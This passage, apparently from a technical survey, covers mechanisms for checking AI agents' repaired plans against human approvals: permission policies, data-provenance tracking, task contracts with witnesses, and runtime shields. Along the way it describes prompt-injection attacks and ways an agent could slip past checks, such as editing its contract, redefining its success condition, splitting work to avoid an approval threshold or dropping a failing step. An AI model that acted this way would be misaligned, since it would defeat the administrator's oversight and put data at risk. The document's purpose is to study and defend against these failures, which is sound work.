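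Such narrow permissions can also block good repairs, because a sensible way around a failure may need a tool that nobody thought to include. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by letting the permissions change during the task. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as one that allows messages only to Alice, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. An SMT solver then checks whether the new policy allows only calls that the old one allowed. If so, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it is an expansion and needs approval.

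Shi and colleagues tested Progent against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. On the ASB benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent. Newer models resist these attacks better, but Progent also reduced the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4, from 6.8% to 0.5%.

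In the main tests, every expansion was approved automatically, so the low attack rates show that the language model wrote good policies but are little evidence of the value of asking for approval. In a separate test, a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and the attack rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so reviewing them may not interrupt the person often. However, the person approves a new permission and may never see the repaired plan that uses it.

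Progent also can't prevent harm that needs no extra permission, such as when an attacker gets a shopping agent to choose one valid product over another. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them by hand.

### Where the data came from

Progent's rules test the value of an argument, but the same value can be safe or unsafe depending on its source. If an agent may email any employee, a rule about recipients allows an employee's address whether the user typed it or an attacker planted it in a document.

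*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a system in which one language model writes a plan from the user's request and another, which has no access to tools, reads untrusted data. An interpreter runs the plan and tracks where each value came from. Each value carries capabilities, which are permissions that determine where it may go, and the interpreter checks them before every tool call. An attacker who alters a file name or a recipient's address therefore can't use the change to send data somewhere forbidden.

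Accounts of CaMeL's drawbacks differ. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo at comparable task performance, whereas Shi and colleagues, who built a rival system, write that it affects utility and requires changes inside the agent. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to prove before execution where the data will flow.

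CaMeL appeared at the SaTML conference in 2026. According to Zhu and Wang, a follow-up called CaMeLoT checks a whole generated plan against temporal rules before execution. A plan that the agent repairs partway through would need to be checked again, but CaMeLoT's description doesn't explicitly cover that.

### Either action, but not both

Suppose the migration agent may read customer records (*r*) and may send email outside the company (*e*), but may not do both. As in Zhu and Wang's example of the failed software release, an allowlist can't express this rule. If the list contains both actions, it permits the forbidden trace *r, e*. If it omits either one, it blocks a harmless trace in which the agent performs only the omitted action.

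The checker therefore has to keep a record of what the agent has done. In LTLf, the rule is ¬(F *r* ∧ F *e*), and its automaton only needs to track which of the two actions has happened. Muruaga's system keeps a list of prohibited pairs and compares each request with the session history. A subagent receives no permission that its parent lacks, and it inherits all of the parent's prohibitions.

Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result didn't depend on whether the model fell for the attack. Data theft on AgentDojo dropped to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the domain. Task completion also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Part of this loss probably comes from how broad the categories are, because a ban on reading confidential files and then sending email also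 blocks harmless emails. The system also blocks only the combinations on the list, so someone has to think of them first.

### Harm within the limits

An envelope lets the administrator state the worst case before anything has gone wrong: however the agent repairs its plan, it will spend at most $50, touch only two databases and send nothing outside the company. This assumes that every action goes through the checker and that the cost ceilings are correct. Muruaga proves a similar bound for delegation, showing that the set of resources a subagent could damage is never larger than its parent's. For these limits, the automated check is arguably better than a fresh review, since a person reading the repaired plan would have to work out the same totals by hand.

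The worst case can still be bad. The plan *b, c, v, c, d*, with its unverified second copy, stays within every limit in the envelope. Deletion is free, so a spending limit doesn't restrict it. A ban on irreversible actions would block this plan, but it would also make the migration impossible, because the job has to end with a deletion. The administrator therefore needs the stricter ordering rule as well as the envelope.

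## Checking a repaired plan against the approval

A repaired plan has to satisfy the ordering rules, the envelope and the goal condition together, starting from what the agent has already done. Few existing tools check all of this. In a review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring gives guarantees only for single steps or short stretches of a task. They rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the most important open problems.

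Zhu and Wang describe a complete check in their work on authorizing an agent's subgoals. Their system treats every repair as a request for authority, and a separate program must grant the request before the agent can act on the repair.

### The contract

In this system, the human approves a "root task contract". One for the migration could look like this:

| Part of the contract | Migration |
|---|---|
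| Starting state | The old database is complete and the new one is empty |
| Permitted traces | Every deletion follows a backup and a verification, with no copying since the verification |
| Forbidden states | The old database is gone while the new one lacks records |
| Resource limits | The envelope, including the $50 budget |
| Duties | Notify the support team |
| Closing condition | The new database holds every record in the backup, and the old database is gone |

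This version uses the stricter deletion rule and adds a duty to send the support team a notice (*n*). The contract also has an identifier and an epoch number that changes whenever somebody replaces the contract.

The agent divides its work into goals under the contract, and a repair replaces one goal with another. The agent has to describe the replacement in the contract's vocabulary of actions, states and limits. It can attach an explanation in plain English, but the checker ignores it, so a persuasive explanation can't help a bad repair pass.

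### The check step by step

Suppose the first copy has timed out and the agent proposes a more careful repair than before. It will run the verification tool to find the missing records, copy them and verify again. If the tool now reports a match, the agent will delete the old database and notify the support team. Otherwise, it will stop and ask the administrator. The check then runs as follows:

1. Take the actions the agent has already executed, which are *b, c*. The failed copy counts, because it put some records in the new database.
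2. Work out what the contract still permits. This is the residual after *b, c*: every continuation in which the agent verifies before any deletion and doesn't copy in between.
3. List everything the repaired plan could do. It has two complete continuations, *v, c, v, d, n* if the databases match and *v, c, v* if they don't.
4. Test whether the residual contains all of them. It contains both. The earlier repair *v, c, d* would fail here because the agent deletes straight after copying.
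5. Predict the states that each continuation could reach and look for forbidden ones. The second copy could fail too, but the agent deletes only after a match, so an accurate verification tool will prevent the loss of any records. A plan that ran *v, c, v, d* whatever the tool reported would obey the ordering rule and fail this test.
6. Add up the resources, including those already spent. The total is at most 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 2 = $39, which is within the budget.
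7. Confirm that the repair keeps every outstanding duty. The agent can remove the duty to notify the support team only with evidence that it has sent the notice. Leaving the duty out of the new plan doesn't cancel it.
8. Confirm that finishing the repaired plan would meet the closing condition. Here, only *v, c, v, d, n* counts as finishing. The repair would fail if the agent had changed the test for success to "the new database answers queries".
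9. Return a verdict.

Zhu and Wang write the test in step 4 as

K ⊆ P ∩ t⁻¹L

L is the set of traces that the contract permits, *t* is the executed trace and t⁻¹L is the residual. K contains every continuation of the repaired plan, and P contains the continuations that the goal above that plan still allows. P matters when the agent has already accepted tighter limits for part of the task. For example, if a goal allows only verification, a repair beneath it can't start copying, even though the contract permits it.

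K must include every continuation that could happen, or the checker may pass a bad repair. Including impossible continuations is safe, but it may make the checker reject a good repair. Zhu and Wang prove that describing the plan more precisely, by removing impossible continuations from K, can't turn a successful safety test into a failed one.

Their mathematical model allows an action to have several outcomes, as step 5 requires, but their software predicts only one outcome for each action in a given state. If an action fails, the software records the failure and requires a new check for the recovery, but it wouldn't explore in advance what would happen if the second copy failed.

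### Four verdicts

| Verdict | Reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Every test succeeded | The repair becomes active |
| Deny | The checker found a definite violation or mismatch | The agent's approved goals stay as they were |
| Indeterminate | The checker couldn't decide, for example because an observation was missing or the plan was too large | The agent can't act on the repair |
| Reauthorize | The relevant policy, state or goals have changed since the agent prepared the request | The agent has to submit the repair for a new check |

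None of the last three outcomes necessarily requires a person. After Deny, the agent can propose another repair. Despite its name, Reauthorize usually means that the checker has to repeat its tests with current information, which it can do alone. Indeterminate is a stronger reason to involve a person, although a more precise description of the plan may also resolve it. The checker could therefore reject several repairs on Saturday night without anyone waking the administrator, who would need to step in only if the agent had no other repair to propose or the checker couldn't reach a decision.

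When every result except Allow blocks a repair, an agent that keeps submitting bad or unclear repairs makes no progress, and the migration could miss its deadline without breaking any other rule.

### Unreviewed code and production traffic

Zhu and Wang's example of the failed software release shows why the checker needs both the executed trace and the closing condition. The agent in this example must record a review before directing live traffic to an unreviewed version.

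Suppose the agent has already selected the unreviewed version. The residual contains "record the review, then direct traffic", but not "direct traffic" alone. A repair that adds the review therefore passes, but one that directs traffic without first recording the review fails the inclusion test, and the checker returns Deny before any traffic moves.

In the example, the bad repair also replaces the closing condition with "production responds". An agent trying to fix an outage could easily make this change, and the new condition would be true even if the unreviewed code were dangerous. The checker rejects the change because meeting the new condition doesn't guarantee the old one. A program that checked only the final state against the original contract would also catch the problem, but not until live traffic had reached the unreviewed code.

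### Approvals that go out of date

A repaired plan can pass the check but become unsafe before the agent carries it out. In the migration, another program could add a record to the old database after the agent has verified the copy. The planned deletion would then destroy the only copy of that record, even though the plan hasn't changed.

Zhu and Wang deal with this by attaching a witness to each repair. The witness contains evidence that the repair meets the contract, tied to that exact repair and to four version numbers: the contract's epoch, the policy version, the state version and the revision of the agent's goals. If the other program's write advances the state version, the witness expires and the system suspends the agent until a repair passes under the new conditions. The agent's own actions don't make the witness expire, because the system updates the trace, the state and the remaining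 permissions together.

The system also checks each protected action again just before execution. It reserves that exact action for a single use, so the agent can't get approval for one database and then delete another. If the agent resends a completed request with the same identifier, perhaps because the reply got lost, the system returns the original receipt instead of running the action again.

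This works only if somebody has declared which changes matter. If the contract doesn't list writes to the old database as relevant, the new record leaves the state version unchanged and the deletion goes ahead. Declaring every change relevant would be impractical, since harmless changes would keep suspending the agent.

Changing the contract always requires the human's approval. The contract is the only thing the human has approved, and an agent that could edit it could make any repair pass by loosening the rule that the repair breaks. Raising the budget from $50 to $80 therefore needs the administrator's approval and starts a new epoch, which Zhu and Wang treat as a new execution. The agent can continue from its earlier actions only if the new contract explicitly accepts them. A language model may draft the new contract, but the draft has no authority until a trusted person or service approves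 it. A policy update is different because it can restrict what the agent does under the contract but can't permit anything outside it.

### What the system guarantees

Zhu and Wang prove that the executed trace stays within the contract and that no protected action causes a forbidden state, provided that all protected actions go through the system and its model of them is accurate. The proof goes through the execution one event at a time. At the start, every continuation open to the agent is safe. An accepted repair replaces these continuations with others that the checker has found safe, and executing an action leaves the rest of a safe continuation.

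An agent may repair its plan many times during a long task. A person who compares each version only with the previous one could approve a hundred small changes that together amount to a different task. In Zhu and Wang's system, every repair has to fit the original contract, so the changes can't accumulate into something the contract forbids.

A second theorem shows that if the agent closes the whole task through the system's rules, the closing condition holds. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will ever close the task. Another proof shows that when the checker can list every possibility exactly, it always finishes, and it allows a current repair if and only if the repair meets all the conditions.

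Listing every possibility can be expensive when several subagents work at once. If they have ℓ₁, ..., ℓₘ actions, the number of ways to interleave them is

(ℓ₁ + ... + ℓₘ)! / (ℓ₁! × ... × ℓₘ!)

Two subagents with four actions each can interleave their actions in 70 orders, and three can do so in 34,650. Zhu and Wang's software examines at most 4,096 combined sequences and accepts at most 256 continuations for one goal. A plan with nine independent yes-or-no branches has 512 continuations, so the software would return Indeterminate.

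Speed is less of a concern within those limits, since the median check took about 0.17 milliseconds with four continuations and 23.5 milliseconds with 256, both short compared with a typical language-model call. For larger plans, Zhu and Wang suggest methods that don't list every trace. With an ordering rule, for example, a checker can follow the plan and the rule's automaton together and record only which pairs of plan position and automaton state it reaches. A branching plan with 40 positions and the five-state deletion automaton gives at most 200 pairs, however many traces the plan has.

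### How the check performed

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair had the same contract, starting state and tools, but the agent's change stayed within the contract in the harmless case and went outside it in the "drifted" case. They compared the full check with five simpler ones, and the table shows the results for the drifted cases.

| Method | Stopped in time | Reached a forbidden state | Other violations let through |
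|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | 4 | 33 | 11 |
| Permitted actions and resources for each goal | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Stated purpose of each step | 9 | 33 | 6 |
| Check of the final state | 4 | 33 | 11 |
| Check of the whole trace and its continuations | 37 | 0 | 11 |
| Full check | 48 | 0 | 0 |

The trace check prevented every forbidden state but let 11 other violations through. Five widened the agent's resources, five used an outdated witness and one combined several subgoals without the required evidence about their order. Zhu and Wang didn't give the trace check the information it needed to catch these violations, so it was bound to miss them. The result supports checking every part of an approval, but it isn't evidence that their system would outperform another given the same information.

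In the drifted cases, the full check returned Deny 43 times and Reauthorize five times. It stopped 38 of the bad repairs before the agent took any protected action. It also completed all 48 harmless cases, as did every simpler method, including the list of permitted actions. The harmless cases therefore provide little evidence of how often a strict check would interfere with real work.

The larger limitation is that Zhu and Wang constructed the cases themselves. The 48 pairs have only 25 distinct structures, and no language model chose the actions. They also ran 32 cases through the tool-running software of two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which tested whether the parts connect correctly. A separately written program agreed with all 96 results and rejected 2,692 deliberately altered records. These tests are good evidence that the software implements the contract rules, but they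 don't show how often agents propose bad repairs or whether an agent can recover after a refusal.

The study also did not survey people on whether they would have accepted the repairs that passed. The contracts determined the correct answers, so if a contract missed something important, a wrong result would still have counted as correct. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and both authors are affiliated with universities and a company, Accentrust.

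### Searching for a permitted repair

A checker can only evaluate the repairs it receives, so an agent might submit ten bad ones and miss a good one. A planner can instead search the residual for a good repair. After the failed copy in the migration, it might find that the agent can copy everything again, verify once and delete if the databases match. This costs at most $37, $2 less than the repair the agent proposed.

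*Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli et al., 2026) develops this kind of search for business processes. A "frame" is a set of constraints within which software may continue a process on its own. The planner treats past events as fixed and looks for the cheapest way to finish. It turns each constraint into an automaton that can also test data and measure time. Every action advances all the automata together, and the plan is complete when each reaches an accepting state.

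The main example is treatment for a hip fracture. A patient with a normal temperature must have surgery within 36 hours of the assessment. A patient who weighs at least 100 kg also needs at least 100 micrograms of anaesthetic at least two hours before surgery. Suppose the assessment was at hour 0, the doctors decided at hour 4 to operate, and the patient had an X-ray at hour 16. The surgery must then take place within the next 20 hours, and a patient who weighs at least 100 kg needs the anaesthetic by hour 34.

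The example trace has already broken another rule, because the X-ray should have come before the decision to operate. No continuation can undo this, but the planner can go on by taking a "reset" action, which returns the broken constraint's automaton to its starting state and adds a penalty. Wittlinger and colleagues designed the frame this way because real constraints can conflict, and a hospital has to keep treating a patient even when no fully compliant plan remains.

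This makes the constraints soft, which is risky for an approval. In the experiments, each reset added a penalty of 1,000 points and each hour of waiting added 10, so breaking a constraint carried the same penalty as waiting 100 hours. An administrator who approved "verify before deleting" probably didn't mean that the agent could skip verification to save enough time. Removing the reset actions would be safer for approved constraints, because the planner would then either find a permitted repair or report that none exists in its model. If none exists, a second search with resets could identify which constraint the administrator could relax with the smallest penalty.

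Wittlinger and colleagues tested 336 combinations of synthetic processes, constraints and starting traces. Each combination took under 35 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent preparing the problem for the planner. The search took at most a little over a second. But the largest frames had only seven constraints besides the process model, and preparation time rose steadily as constraints and parallel branches were added.

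They also note that the planner may avoid the condition that activates a constraint, because meeting the constraint would add waiting time. Suppose the migration agent must get a manager's approval before copying more than 10,000 records at once. A planner that minimizes delay could split the copy into smaller batches and never need the approval. An agent could do the same, but a search for the fastest permitted plan is especially likely to find such gaps.

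### Closeness to the old plan

When several repairs pass the check, the agent could choose the one closest to the plan the administrator saw. Fox and colleagues call this closeness stability and argue that it is valuable in itself. Their repair method could also produce new plans more efficiently than replanning did. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* presents the first method guaranteed to find a repair as close as possible to the original plan.

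A repair can be very close to the old plan and still violate the approval. Fox and colleagues' measure ignores order, so *b, c, d, v* is at distance zero from the approved plan even though it deletes before verifying. The repair *b, c, b, v, c, v, d* adds three actions but satisfies the strict deletion rule and costs at most $44.

A measure that accounts for the order of steps would detect the first problem, but it would still measure how much the plan changed, not how much the change matters. Changing one email address could send every customer record to a stranger. Minimizing the distance can even favour removing a protection. If the verification tool breaks, skipping verification changes one step, while finding another way to compare the databases may change several, so the closest repair is to skip verification unless the planner's model makes it a requirement for deletion.

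In Tewari's model, if the penalty for each changed action is high enough, repair is preferable to replanning no matter how much of the old plan is broken, even when a new plan would do the job better. But an administrator who approved constraints relies mainly on those constraints, so changes that stay within them should cause the administrator little trouble. Such changes could still disrupt a support team that arranged its shifts around the original schedule.

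It therefore makes sense to check conformity first and use closeness only to choose between repairs that pass. Closeness is also useful when no repair passes and the agent has to ask the administrator, because a person can review two changed steps faster than a completely new plan.

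## Runtime shields that block actions during execution

A repaired plan can pass the check and still run into unexpected conditions during execution. A monitor reports a problem when an action breaks a constraint, which may be too late to prevent the damage. A shield intervenes earlier, blocking any action that would leave the agent unable to guarantee that it can avoid a violation.

### A deletion without a notice

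Suppose the administrator adds a rule to the migration: customers must receive a notice within two actions after the agent deletes the old database. If *m* is true wherever the notice goes out, the rule is

G(*d* → (X *m* ∨ X X *m*))

The notification service sometimes goes down, and the agent can send the notice only while the service is up. While it is up, the agent can also queue the notice in advance (*q*). A separate server then sends the notice right after the deletion, even if the service has gone down by then.

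Suppose the agent deletes the database with nothing queued, and the service then fails for an hour. A monitor allows the deletion because the agent hasn't broken the rule yet. Two actions later the monitor reports a violation, but by then the agent can only send a late notice. Agent-C would also have allowed the deletion, because some continuation could still satisfy the rule at that point.

A shield uses a stricter test, allowing an action only if the agent can still follow the rule afterward, whatever the environment does. Dynamic controllability applies the same idea to actions whose durations the agent can't choose.

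### The safety game

A program can find the actions to refuse by treating execution as a game. In each round, the environment moves first (here, the service is either up or down), and then the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a violation. The table shows where the actions lead if the agent deletes the database only once.

| State | If the service is up | If the service is down |
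|---|---|---|
| Start | *q* leads to Queued, *d* to Two left, anything else to Start | *d* leads to Two left, anything else to Start |
| Queued | *d* leads to Settled, anything else to Queued | The same |
| Two left | *m* leads to Settled, anything else to One left | Every action leads to One left |
| One left | *m* leads to Settled, anything else to Violation | Every action leads to Violation |

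"Settled" and "Violation" are final. The program begins with every state except "Violation" and removes any state in which the environment has a move that the agent can't answer:

W₀ = every state except Violation

Wₖ₊₁ = { *s* in Wₖ : for every environment move *e*, some action *a* leads from *s* to a state in Wₖ }

The first round removes "One left", because every action there leads to a violation if the service is down. The second removes "Two left", because a service failure there forces the game into "One left". The third removes nothing, because an agent in "Start" can choose not to delete the database. Further rounds would leave the set unchanged, so the program has reached a fixed point. This set, W, is the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that keep the game inside it.

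In "Start", the shield therefore blocks the deletion even if the service is up at that moment, because it could go down immediately afterwards. The agent may carry out *b, c, v, q, d* but not *b, c, v, d*.

Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) developed this approach for hardware in *Shield Synthesis*. One of their examples was a traffic-light controller with a rare bug that switched the green light directly from a farm road to a highway. The shield turned both lights red for one step, then let the controller resume. The shield's internal alarm goes off when the controller leaves the winning region, which can happen well before any visible error.

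In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) extended shields to agents that learn by trial and error. They built the game from two automata, one for the rule and one for a simplified model of the environment. In one example, an agent controls the valve of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow. An open valve lets in up to two litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks the agent from opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because up to six more litres could flow in before the valve can close.

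### Before or after the agent's choice

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put a shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-posed shield waits for the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) explains that both versions can come from the same solution of the game, so they permit the same actions.

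Replacing a blocked action makes sense for a traffic light, which has to show a signal at all times. It suits an approved migration less well, because the shield could carry out a step that neither the agent nor the administrator chose. A migration agent can usually wait a few seconds, so the shield can refuse the action and let the agent propose another.

Both papers also require minimal interference, meaning the shield should restrict the agent only when safety requires it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields meet this requirement. If the agent took an action the shield refuses, some environment consistent with the model could cause a violation, however well the agent acted afterwards.

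The result depends on the model. If the model includes a possible failure of the notification service, the shield will refuse the deletion even if the service has run for ten years without failing. Because a shield interferes as little as possible, it also does not make a weak rule stricter. Under the loose deletion rule, it would let the agent delete the original once there was an unverified second copy, just as the checker did.

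### What a risk threshold permits

Almost every real action has some chance of going wrong. If the queue loses one notice in a million, the environment in the game can always choose that outcome, so the shield would never allow the deletion. Probabilistic shields instead allow actions with a small risk, and the approver has to set the limit as a number.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced one version. For each action, a program calculates the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve afterwards. The shield allows action *a* if

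δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk(safest available action)

An approver could easily misread δ. A value of 0.5 allows an action up to twice as risky as the safest one available. If the safest action has a 1% risk, the limit is 2%, while a 30% risk makes it 60%. If the safest action has no risk, the shield allows only riskless actions. An agent that can always wait safely could therefore never delete the database, so this version wouldn't solve the problem with the queue.

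An absolute limit is easier to understand but can still mislead. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) normally allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for a fixed number of steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If θ is 1%, an agent could take a new 1% risk at every step, and after 50 steps the chance of at least one violation would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If no action meets the limit, the shield allows the safest action and any that are nearly as safe, however dangerous they are.

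An approver probably wants a limit on the risk of the whole task. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield can't always enforce such a limit without blocking agents that would have respected it. Suppose the agent will receive either the customer database or the invoice database, with equal probability. With either one, it can work safely or take a shortcut that is certain to lose records. The administrator accepts a 50% risk overall, an unrealistic figure that keeps the arithmetic simple.

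An agent that would take the shortcut only with invoices is within the limit, and so is one that would take it only with customer records. An agent that would take it with both will certainly lose records. But the shield observes only the case that arises. If it allows the shortcut with both databases, it fails to stop the third agent, and if it blocks the shortcut with either one, it interferes with an acceptable agent.

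Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in the cases that didn't arise. It never blocks an acceptable agent, but it can let an unacceptable one through. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst and guarantees that the limit holds, but in their experiments it permitted only the actions an ordinary shield would have.

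A third option is to decide in advance where the agent may take the risk, for example by allowing the shortcut with invoices and forbidding it with customer records. This keeps the guarantee and permits more actions. Heck and colleagues build such shields automatically from logs of what an agent has tried, but the result depends on the order of the log entries. An administrator would presumably prefer to choose which records to put at risk.

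*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead builds the limit into the model of the task, so any policy that chooses actions based on the model's current state stays within the limit. All these guarantees also need accurate probabilities. People can estimate these for a machine that has run thousands of times, but estimating them is much harder for a web service the agent is using for the first time.

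### Shields for language-model agents

When a shield refuses an action, a language-model agent can propose another, but this takes time. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a shield on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, with and without an attacker's instructions in its input. No shielded run reached the prohibited state. The shield refused 4.6 calls per run without an attack and 2.4 with one, so it disrupted ordinary runs more than attacked ones. In a separate experiment designed to isolate the shield's effect, enforcement added a median of two tool calls and one round of planning.

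*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that also advises the agent on what to do next. It enforces written procedures, such as a company's rules for business travel. In the main example, an agent must check the distance before booking anything, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. The user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago without giving an urgent reason.

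A language model translates the procedure into LTLf formulas for the order of calls and SMT constraints for their arguments. MENTOR then turns the formulas into a game in which the agent chooses a call and the environment chooses its result. Each position in the game records the residual, which is what the rest of the trace must still satisfy.

MENTOR uses this game to compute a strategy template that marks unsafe and progressing calls at every position. Unsafe calls would break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable. Progressing calls bring the agent closer to meeting an outstanding obligation. The agent may choose any call that isn't unsafe and has permitted arguments, so it can still do useful things that the template doesn't mark as progress.

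In the example, the agent first tries to book a train. MENTOR blocks the call, quotes the distance rule and suggests the exact call that would check the distance. The check returns 700 km, so a flight is allowed. The agent then tries to book business class. This call comes in the right order, but its argument breaks a constraint, so the SMT solver finds a permitted value and MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy class. Until a booking succeeds, MENTOR also blocks the call that ends the task.

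MENTOR can deliver its decisions as text in the tool's output, which Anand and colleagues call a prompt shield. If it has access to the model's next-token probabilities, it can also act as a token shield, which prevents the model from writing an unsafe tool name and makes one that advances the task more likely. The finished call still needs a check, because two arguments that are each acceptable can break a rule together.

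Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and counted the task as a success only if all five runs succeeded. The table shows the resulting success rate for two proprietary models in three of the four domains of MANTRA, a benchmark by the same four authors.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, no shield | GPT-5.4 mini, prompt shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, no shield | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompt shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
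| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Each figure has a standard error of five to seven percentage points, so the small improvement for Haiku in retail could be chance. The gains were much larger for weak models on AgentOrca, a benchmark from another group. On its 51 banking tasks, the prompt shield raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0% to 76%, but Qwen3.6 27B only from 82% to 90%. The strongest current models may therefore gain less, but Anand and colleagues didn't test them.

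MENTOR's advice about the next step probably accounts for part of the improvement. In the operations domain, the small model Gemma 4 had a success rate of 51% without a shield and 72% with MENTOR's prompt shield. With AgentSpec, which enforces rules without suggesting a next step, the rate was 62%, although Anand and colleagues had written its rules with the same translation procedure as MENTOR's. With DynaGuard, which has a language model judge each call, the rate fell to 28%.

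MENTOR decides by fixed rules, but some of the facts it uses come from a second language model, called the labeler, which extracts them from the user's request and any free-text tool results. If the labeler wrongly records that the traveller has an urgent reason, the shield may allow business class. MENTOR also checks only tool calls, so it can't stop an agent from telling a customer something false.

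### When the game is too large

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023) reports that the computation needed to build and solve a basic safety game is proportional to the number of states. The number of states grows quickly. If the migration depends on 20 services that can each be up or down, the environment has 2^20 states, or about a million. Combining them with the five-state deletion automaton gives more than five million.

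Long deadlines also add states, because the shield has to count the remaining steps. For one pattern in Bloem and colleagues' tests, raising the bound from 12 steps to 16 increased the construction time from 5.4 seconds to 377. Other patterns took about half a minute with a bound of 256 steps. These times were measured on a laptop from over a decade ago, using a method that does more than solve a basic game, since it also limits how long the shield may override the system.

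Jansen and colleagues kept their models manageable by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety and looking only ten steps ahead. In a version of the arcade game Pac-Man, this reduced the model from about 10^50 states to 10^12, and the largest shield took about six hours to compute. On a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. On the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, because ten steps of warning weren't enough to avoid being surrounded. A shield with a short look-ahead can also fail to block an early migration step that causes trouble much later.

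### When the model is wrong

A shield's guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the model allows. Alshiekh and colleagues build this into the game by counting the agent as the winner if the environment does something the model rules out. This is reasonable for constructing a shield, since nothing can protect against every conceivable event, but it gives the approver no protection against events the model rules out. If the server holding the queued notice can crash but the model excludes crashes, the shield will allow the deletion and the customers may never hear about it. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach.

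The guarantee also requires the agent to start inside the winning region. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes that no strategy can ensure safety from outside it. When an agent repairs a plan, the failure may already have taken it outside the region. For example, if someone switches on the shield just after a deletion with no notice queued, the shield can't guarantee that the notice will go out in time. A program should therefore confirm that the current state is in the winning region before anyone relies on the shield, and return the decision to a person if it isn't.

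### When no allowed action helps

Inside the winning region, the agent always has at least one allowed action, but that action may be useless. Suppose the notification service stays down all Sunday evening. The agent can't queue the notice, so the shield blocks the deletion, and the agent can follow the notice rule only by waiting past the deadline. If the administrator had added the deadline to the shield's rules, even the starting state would fall outside the winning region, because the agent can't guarantee that it will both queue the notice and meet the deadline.

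MENTOR's advice can't help an agent whose only useful tool is broken, but it helps one that has overlooked a permitted option. In one of the travel tasks, AgentSpec blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs, and in five of them the agent never booked a flight, although economy class was available.

Jansen and colleagues propose temporarily weakening the shield when the agent stops making progress. On MANTRA, after 25 tool calls, MENTOR lets the task end even if obligations are outstanding. These are practical choices for a game or a benchmark, but an approved constraint shouldn't become weaker because the agent is stuck. The migration agent should stop and tell the administrator which rule is blocking it, since only the administrator can decide whether the notice or the deadline matters more.

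## Why a plan that passes safety checks may no longer reach its goal

An agent that does nothing breaks none of the administrator's safety rules, because it never deletes data without a backup, spends money or sends anything outside the company. A checker that tests only such rules will therefore pass a repair even if the plan no longer completes the migration.

### What the deletion rule permits

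The migration has so few actions that every case can be counted. If the agent uses each of them at most once (backup *b*, copy *c*, verification *v*, deletion *d*), it can produce 65 sequences: one empty, four with a single action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. The loose deletion rule, that *d* must come after *b* and *v*, permits 26 of them:

| What the agent does | Sequences | Example |
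|---|---|---|
| Never deletes the old database | 16 | *b, c, v*, or nothing at all |
| Deletes without ever copying | 2 | *b, v, d* |
| Copies only after deleting | 2 | *b, v, d, c* |
| Copies after verifying, then deletes | 3 | *b, v, c, d* |
| Copies, verifies, then deletes | 3 | *b, c, v, d* |

Only the three sequences in the last row complete the migration with a verified copy, assuming every action works. In *b, v, d*, the agent backs up the old database, runs the verification tool and deletes the old database without copying anything to the new one. The tool would have reported that the new database was empty, but the rule requires only that the tool run.

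Tightening the rule helps only partly. The stricter version, which forbids copying between the last verification and the deletion, removes the three sequences in the fourth row but still permits *b, v, d*. A rule that requires the tool to have found a match would block that plan too, leaving the three good sequences and the 16 in which the agent never deletes anything. Those 16 would still pass because an agent can comply with any set of prohibitions by taking none of the forbidden actions.

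An agent doesn't choose its plan at random, so these counts aren't probabilities. But agents repair plans after something has failed, and the failed step may be the one the goal depends on. If the copy keeps timing out, the easiest way to get a plan that runs to the end is to omit the copy.

### What the original review supplied

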